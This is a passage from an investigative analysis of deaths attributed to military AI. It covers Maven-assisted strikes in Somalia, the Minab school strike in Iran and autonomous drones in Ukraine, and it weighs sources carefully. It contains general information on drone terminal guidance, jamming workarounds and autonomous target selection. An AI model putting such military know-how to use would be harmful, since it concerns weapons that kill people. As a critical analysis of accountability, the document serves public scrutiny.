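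The looser rules covered only about the last nine months of the first period but presumably all of the second, so the comparison partly measures the change in rules. Starting the first period in April 2017 would remove much of that effect, but it would leave only about eight months of earlier strikes for comparison. The comparison also treats Maven as present from December 2017, although the operators had disconnected it for some of that time.

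The rise in strikes fits Maven's aim of finding more targets faster, though Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to study enough cases to draw significant conclusions without that information.

### Whether better detection saves civilians

Maven's defenders argue that AI makes strikes more precise. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The best evidence for this comes from a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but in a later test on the same video, Maven detected the shepherd in less than a second.

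The comparison is fair, and in another strike those 39 seconds could be the difference between holding fire and killing someone. But one clip doesn't show how often the software raises false alarms. Long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. An analyst who has to dismiss that many false markers may also dismiss a correct one that shows a shepherd.

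Detecting a person is also different from recognising a civilian, so an extra detection can save or end a life, depending on who the commander takes the person to be. In one of its first successes in Somalia, Maven spotted someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom no human screener had seen. At Barisha, the same ability led to an attack on three men who, by the survivor's account, were on their way home from work.

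Other arguments for Maven concern strikes in which it played no part. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had used AI on its drone feeds sooner, and blamed Google's resistance for the delay. Another member, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Neither backed the claim with a test, such as running the software on the original footage.

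A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus finds this easy to dispute, since AI can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss. But Kraus considers the net effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

Strikes in Somalia became 2.4 times as frequent, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total civilian deaths level. American officials have praised Maven largely for its speed. One told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster and allowed the US to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. A military might well kill fewer civilians if it used the saved time to check targets, but it might kill more if it used the time for additional strikes. Shabibi found no evidence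 that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the Somali data do not show that it increased harm or made targeting less accurate.

### Why civilian-harm reviews leave out the software

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same place and under the same rules. The military's reviews of civilian harm do not make this comparison possible. Reviewers ask whether an American strike "more likely than not" caused a casualty, a standard that the Department of War (2026) still used in its latest annual report. Airwars has gone through hundreds of the underlying assessments and says that reviewers have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

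A reviewer can therefore accept a death and close the case without finding out whether Maven proposed the target. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Centcom's statement that it had "no way of knowing" implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. Without such a record, it cannot trace the intelligence that led to a strike.

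The gap does not seem to have a technical cause. Manson told Hendrix that people she had interviewed said these systems tag every piece of data, which could make decisions easier to trace. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Reviewers could copy that disclosure into their reports, along with the names of the software and the person who approved its output.

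Secrecy would remain a problem even if the military kept complete records. US Southern Command declined to say whether Maven had played a role in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. A spokesperson called the tools "non-disclosable", according to theiceman in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. In Somalia, less information has been made public as the bombing has increased. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

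Luck played a large part in making the known cases public. Airwars could connect al-Rawi's death to AI because Moore had given an interview, and the reported link at Barisha emerged from a book more than six years after the raid. Where no official has talked, a researcher may know which civilian died and when, but not whether AI was involved in the strike. The documented deaths are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the military can say how much higher the true number is.

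## Iran: the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The Minab strike matters for counting AI-caused deaths because it was a single event, apparently nobody meant to kill schoolchildren, and more than 100 people died, which is the threshold in several forecasts of an AI disaster. The Pentagon also held an inquiry that reportedly covered the software, which reviewers of earlier American strikes did not examine. But it had not published the findings by late October, and most of what outsiders know about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

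### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood beside, or by some accounts inside, a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US had classified the building as a naval facility. New walls and entrances later divided the school from the rest of the compound. The Washington Post and outside experts used satellite images to date the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried their analysis, also reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

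In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported these details. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

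The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The US Government Accountability Office criticised the system's long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria was 10 or even 20 years old. Outdated data could therefore have caused the original mistake at Minab without any AI.

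The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the military had relied on seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. The entrances and the play area were there by then, and an analyst noticed the changes that same year. Either nobody examined the images closely, or somebody did and trusted the label anyway.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that officials told CNN senior officers had ignored alerts about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran for the sake of "expediency". The officials said this led directly to the strike. The alerts were general, so they do not show that anyone had warned commanders about this particular building.

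### From the list to the strike

Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility when planners prepared the first day's attacks. According to Bloomberg, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and proposes targets, then recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, adds that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that it ordered or carried out the attack. Maven had also been a decision-support system in Iraq and Syria.

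*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that before the military added large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, the system could process only about 1,000 targets a day, a fifth of its later capacity. Manson's figures are for targets processed, not targets hit. The Wall Street Journal put the number hit in the first days at just over 3,000.

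At such a pace, even a low error rate produces frequent errors. Nobody has published the real rate, but if one entry in 1,000 were as wrong as the school's, a military that strikes 100 targets a day would hit a wrongly listed site about once every ten days, and one that strikes 1,000 a day would hit one about every day.

People should have checked the site several times before the attack, according to the usual procedure described in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. Military lawyers scrutinise Centcom's list of fixed targets, and reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anybody asked for this comparison before the Minab strike.

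Staff can also vet a target, an optional step in which they check the accuracy of the intelligence behind it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is again unclear whether it vetted them. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Somebody approved the target, but the public does not know how long that person spent on it or what they saw on the screen.

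The attack came before midday, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which called within days for a war-crimes investigation. UN investigators later concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the building directly, along with 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. A stray missile is therefore an unlikely explanation. The weapons probably hit what the planners had aimed at, and the error lay in the choice of target.

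### How many people died

The best count is probably from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which had six months to work on it. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports both these figures and those of Minab's prosecutor, who counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. Amnesty International also gives a total of 156. Press reports on the mission's findings vary slightly, and *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156 dead, with the prosecutor's breakdown.

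Earlier totals were higher. In March, Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths, according to a briefing by Amnesty International (2026). The judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. American outlets reported at least 165 deaths in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

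The highest of these tolls, 182, may come from a misunderstanding. In July a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT attributed to Iranian state media a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. But AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 168 as the state media's figure for everyone who died, and 14 adults would be too few to include the 26 teachers.

Every count that separates children from adults includes more than 100 dead children, so the remaining uncertainty about the toll doesn't affect whether Minab was large enough to be the kind of disaster that forecasters discuss. Whether it qualifies as one depends on what caused the deaths and how a particular forecast is worded.

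### Suspicion of AI and the case for blaming people

At first, people argued publicly about whose missile had hit the school. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, President Donald Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of a military inquiry, the United States was responsible and outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake.

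People also suspected early on that AI was involved, partly because Anthropic had fallen out publicly with the Pentagon just before the strike and reporters already knew that the military used Claude. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what role AI had played, "if any", in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026).

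Albergotti's article, published six days later, blamed people. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, argued that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that analysts choose well in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their view, human analysts had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The school appeared in Iranian business listings.

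Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have prevented it. That is plausible for a program set to look for schools, but Maven reportedly relied on an existing record to recommend a site.

The sources were mostly describing how the US normally selects targets, and seem to have known less about how it selected this one. They were right that the error began with people. But Albergotti's conclusion that the early speculation about AI "turned out to be wrong" is now harder to defend, because officials involved in the Pentagon's review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site.

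In April, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon would be to blame whether or not AI contributed to the strike, a question Crootof leaves open. American forces had made similar mistakes before. In 2015 they struck a medical facility in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people, and in 2021 they misidentified the victims of a drone strike in Kabul. In both cases, Crootof writes, the operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed.

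Crootof thinks AI makes this kind of mistake more dangerous because it lets the same number of people attack more targets using the same bad data. Keeping a person in the process does not help much. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, including the aircraft's size, but they trusted the display and shot down the plane, killing 290 people.

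Crootof argues that the Pentagon knew how to reduce such risks and stopped trying. In 2022 it adopted a plan to limit civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people for the work. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so better checks could have saved many lives. Under Hegseth, the department dropped the policies and eliminated the posts.

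This is a strong argument about who should answer for the deaths, but it does not fully explain what caused them. A careless process and a tool that speeds it up can both be causes. Crootof's own point about bad data affecting more targets describes one way AI could contribute. The Afghan strikes show that people can make such mistakes without AI, but they do not show whether people would have made this one without it.

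### What the inquiry reportedly found about Maven

In September Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's internal review, citing officials who had taken part in it. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this list, but its headline names only AI, which goes well beyond what the officials said. Overreliance on AI was one of several failures, and it was a failure in how people used the software.

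Bloomberg's sources said some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir considered the military's job, and possibly nobody performed it.

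In Palantir's view, the software worked. It received an outdated record that described the site as a military facility, and it recommended the site for attack. The fault would then lie with the staff, who treated the recommendation as though someone had verified it. This is automation bias, although the staff trusted the software to verify the target, which it may never have been built to do.

But the satnav's maker could reasonably have foreseen that drivers would trust the map. Software can easily compare a record's date with today's, or a site's coordinates with a public map. If Maven ranked hundreds of sites without warning that some entries were years old, its design encouraged users to assume that somebody had checked them. The strength of this objection depends on details that are not public. The users bear more of the fault if Maven's screen displayed the age of each record, but Palantir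 and whoever wrote the training bear more if the training led users to expect a warning.

The software and its users probably both failed, the users more so. People made the wrong entry, left the analyst's note where commanders would not see it, ignored the warnings and cut the civilian-harm team. Maven's most likely contribution was to carry the old error into an attack plan within minutes, which left less time for anyone to notice it.

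It is harder to say whether the children would have lived if the military had not used Maven. The compound had probably been on Centcom's list for years, and the US might have attacked it anyway. But if CSIS is right about the tenfold increase, planners without Maven could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day. They would have had to leave most of the others, perhaps including Minab, until days later, when the school might have been empty.

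Some targeting experts think more AI is the remedy. They told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence.

Whether this works will depend on the method. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The data became public in 2024, so the current software may do better. Checking a public map would not require Maven to recognise anything in a photograph, and would have had a good chance of finding this school.

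### The UN's legal finding and the human decision

The UN mission's report, published in mid-September, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the central reasoning, which Anzalone quotes, the mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the neighbouring base. The mission found that American forces had not verified the target thoroughly enough to learn that it was a working school, and called this failure "beyond mere negligence". It held that the US had acted wilfully, in the legal sense that includes recklessness.

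The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. Centcom denies carrying out that attack. EconoTimes describes the Minab finding as the crime of making a civilian object the object of an attack, but the mission's own statement, quoted by AP, refers to an indiscriminate attack.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot try anyone. Its members are independent experts who do not work for the UN (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). According to Shalev, they wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

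A finding of recklessness does not depend on software, because the US would have had the same duty to verify the target if an officer had copied it from a paper list. The finding is relevant to Crootof's fear that people accused of recklessness can escape responsibility by pleading that accidents happen in war. Even if the US was reckless, the deaths can still be called unintended, because it meant to destroy the building but, as far as anyone has shown, did not know that children were inside.

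Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. This was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where the witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

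David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said at a conference on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting for the strike but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is very likely correct and agrees with Bloomberg's account, but it does not address the witnesses' concern. A commander who approves a strike based on a recommendation from Maven and a record describing a naval base has made a decision, but has no more chance of finding the school than the software had.

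### What the Pentagon has not released

The Pentagon had the main findings within weeks. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom in March, and Centcom received the results in April, according to CNN's sources. An official said the further delay was because the mistakes went back years and needed more examination. On 19 May Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end". Cooper also conceded, according to Shalev, that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

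By early July, military leaders had not ordered a separate intelligence review, although Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always examine all the available images and reports after a noteworthy strike. One of CNN's sources said the agency could not do this while the independent inquiry was under way. Another official said Centcom had "locked down" the investigation and blocked others from looking into it, even though the interviews might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran.

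On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by the 26th when the findings would be made public. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections in November. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October. On 2 November, the day before the elections, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

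Without the inquiry's text, the claim that Maven recommended the school depends on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. They took part in the review, so they were better placed to know than the people who spoke to Albergotti in March. But the list of contributing failures doesn't rank them, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the investigators considered the reliance on Maven decisive or mentioned it in passing.

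*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026), a proposal in Congress, would go further than releasing this one inquiry by requiring the defence secretary to report on the use of AI in planning, carrying out and evaluating strikes in Iran between 28 February and 10 June. The school's entry was probably not the only old one in the database, and the report might show how many other targets Maven recommended from records that nobody had checked.

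## Ukraine: drones that select or pursue targets by themselves

In Gaza, Iraq and Iran, software reportedly helped people decide what to attack. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, software also flies some of the weapons. Usually it steers a drone towards a target that a pilot has already chosen. But in two reported cases, drones selected targets without a pilot and killed a few Russian soldiers in about 2024 and three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These are very few deaths for such a large war, but it is harder to argue that a human decided on them because nobody approved the final target.

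### From a piloted drone to one that searches

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually a quadcopter, that carries a camera and explosives. The pilot watches live video from the camera and steers by radio. The pilot finds the target, decides to attack it and flies the drone into it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone makers, reports that these missions usually succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, or 30% to 50% with highly skilled pilots.

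With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target, such as a truck, and the software flies the drone over the last stretch. The software stores the target's appearance and follows it, even if it moves. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) gives the length of this last stretch as several hundred metres.

The software can lose its target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If someone had been standing by the debris, the software would have killed a person whom no pilot had chosen.

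Some programs also point out possible targets. The Ukrainian ZIR kit can detect soldiers, tanks and trucks from a kilometre away, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A pilot who only confirms what the program has found has much the same role as an officer who approves a nominated target.

A drone that searches for targets by itself is an autonomous weapon. People program the area to search and the kinds of object to attack, but nobody sees the specific target before the drone hits it. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. They flew in test groups of two to six. Nobody appears to have linked a particular death to these drones.

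Terminal guidance and autonomous attack need much the same parts: a camera, a small computer and a program that recognises objects. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Gerald Mako, warns that military institutions are not set up for weapons whose abilities can grow with a software update. A count of drones with onboard AI computers would therefore not show how many choose their own targets.

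### Why jamming leads to more autonomy

A radio-controlled drone depends on two signals, the pilot's commands and the returning video. A jammer drowns out both by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control as the drone nears its target. Hills and buildings can also block the signals, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

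Terminal guidance solves this problem if the pilot can mark the target before the signal fails. According to CSIS, it raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures may be too high, because many of CSIS's interviewees make or use the technology and "success" can mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target. A Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

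Terminal guidance is less useful when jamming starts earlier in the flight. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia had placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. A pilot who loses the video that early may never see a target to mark, and the drone is then wasted unless its software finds one.

Drones can also avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the commands and video without a radio signal. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, describes cable as the earlier answer to jamming and AI targeting as the next phase, with countermeasures to cable already in development. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the FPV drones in some Russian units use cable, compared with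 about 15% in Ukraine's forces.

Ukraine also wants autonomy because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS found that Ukraine's military wants to take people out of direct combat wherever machines can replace them. Autonomous features also shorten training to between half an hour and a day. A shortage of skilled pilots would make autonomy more attractive even without jamming.

### How many drones use AI, and how many casualties drones cause

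The most reliable figure comes from CSIS, which reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That is about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year.

No measured share appears to have been published for 2025 or 2026. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range winged drones. Both accounts could be right if most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. Price is not a major obstacle, since The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

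The share is therefore probably well above 0.5% now, but most of these drones still seem to need a pilot. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision. In June, Defense One reported that AI products at least partly control a growing number of Ukrainian drones and ground robots, but this could include AI used for navigation.

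*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, attributes 60% of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. In Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that drones carried out more than 90% of strikes on the enemy and that about 167,000 Russian soldiers had been killed or seriously wounded since the start of the year. The 90% is a share of strikes, not casualties, and all three figures are Ukraine's claims about its enemy.

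Any estimate of AI casualties depends almost entirely on the share of drones with guidance software, which is unknown, so drone casualties should not be treated as AI casualties. The table shows estimates for three possible shares, assuming that drones with the software hit 75% of the time and others 15% (the midpoints of CSIS's ranges), that every hit does equal harm, and that FPV drones cause 60% of Russian losses.

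| Share of FPV drones with guidance software | Their share of FPV hits | Their share of all Russian losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 36% | 21% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |

Applying these shares to Fedorov's 167,000 gives a range from about 2,500 to more than 80,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones with guidance software. This range is too wide to be useful as an estimate, and even its lower end depends on a share from 2024.

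Even an exact figure would not show how many people died because of AI. If an unguided drone hits 15% of the time, eight of them have about a 73% chance of at least one hit, roughly the same as a single guided drone. A soldier killed by the guided drone might otherwise have died in the fifth or eighth unguided attack. The software causes additional deaths if the target would have escaped before an unguided drone hit, or if the army uses the drones it saves to kill someone else.

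Some highly automated drones aren't meant to kill people. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other aircraft, account for nearly 30% of the aircraft Ukraine destroys in the air, and succeed up to 95% of the time when AI assists them. Most of the aircraft they destroy are presumably drones, so using AI in more interceptors could save lives on the ground.

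### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who had supplied the technology and co-owns the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian account of the interview, describes how ten quadcopters in the test flew three to five kilometres towards the front line in about ten minutes. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. He told New Scientist that "there is no connection to the drone at all", so nobody could watch the attack or call it off.

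Afterwards the unit inspected the area with piloted drones. It found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", in Kokhanovskyy's words, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. No recording shows the attacks. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and he did not name the unit.

Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) called the interview the most compelling evidence yet that AI alone had killed people. UNITED24 Media noted two months later that the interviewee's statements were still the only evidence that soldiers had died this way. Both descriptions are fair because there was so little other evidence to compare the interview with.

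The inspection is weak evidence because mines, shells and piloted drones also kill soldiers at the front. To rule these out, the unit would have needed pictures of the same place just before the test, or fragments of the drones beside the bodies. Kokhanovskyy mentioned neither, though the unit may have had them. He also had a commercial reason to present the technology as effective. But his account was modest and somewhat awkward for his government, so he is unlikely to have invented the whole test.

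Even the test's date is uncertain. Kokhanovskyy said it took place about two years before the interview, in mid-2024, but also that it took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

Kokhanovskyy stressed that the test was a one-off. "We never implemented it more widely," he says in Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he said the project had not progressed because of existing restrictions. The defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an attack, though Kokhanovskyy said that officials and companies were discussing whether to relax them. The ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test.

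The results may not have been good enough to justify a wider rollout either. If the inspection found everything, between one and three of the ten drones hit a target, since a single explosion could have destroyed the truck and killed both men. That is far below the 70% to 80% that CSIS reports for drones with a pilot and autonomous navigation. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved.

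Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that choose targets independently. As of late August, no deaths from those tests were publicly known.

Kokhanovskyy's drones may not have been the first to kill in this way. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that in 2020 drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack, or had killed anyone while doing so.

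### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, a small winged drone called a Molniya, failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded. The fragments killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that all three died later of their injuries, Bubynets in hospital.

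Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation based on findings by Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. They believed the operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software would choose the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons. The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending out radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them at the end of their flight.

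It does not show that the drones chose their own targets. A drone could fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, using a camera and stored pictures of the ground to stay on course. The investigators found such pictures on the drones' small Nvidia computers. The model, a Jetson Orin, is a general-purpose computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars, so its presence alone proves little about what a weapon does. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile.

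The strongest evidence is the code. Russia had not encrypted the data, and the investigators said they could read which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would not need such a list.

But it is unclear how much of this code came from the drone that killed the three civilians. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Meduza notes that the wreck of the fatal drone does not appear in The New York Times' article, although the investigators had examined it. The reporters saw and photographed two others. It is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that similar drones in the same series of attacks ran similar software.

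The physical evidence also comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product. It denied selling them in Russia and said resellers offer them widely. Nvidia's confirmation supports the identification of the hardware but not the interpretation of the code. Russia does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and once advised the Ukrainian government, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. She had been sceptical of such claims. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview about the CSIS study, reported her view that "killer robots" were not yet in use on the Ukrainian battlefield. Her change of view adds some support to the claim, but it depends on the same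 wreckage.

Even if the investigators are right about the software, it is debatable whether the drone chose its target. People chose the petrol station, so if that was the target, the software only handled the final approach. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it, because no operator had singled one out. Treating the tank as the target fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better, but the drone had far less to choose from than Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, which could attack anything they found in their area. Meduza's description of a drone "guided entirely" by AI leaves out an important human decision, the choice of the petrol station.

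It is also possible that the software had not yet picked out a tank when the drone hit the wall. Either way, the three people died, as far as anyone can tell, because the drone flew badly. Their deaths were not the result of the software mistaking them for something else. Better navigation might have spared them, or the drone might have hit a row of propane tanks.

Deaths like these will probably become harder to document. Mako notes that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were able to learn what they did because some drones failed to explode and Russia had left the data readable. Ukrainian companies already encrypt the AI software on their drones to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia did the same, investigators could recover a drone's computer intact and still not know what targets it was programmed to find.

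### Intended and unintended deaths

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones were working as intended when they killed the Russian soldiers, even though no person selected the men who died. The drones' operators wanted to destroy whatever was in that part of the front line, and the law of war generally allows an army to kill enemy soldiers.

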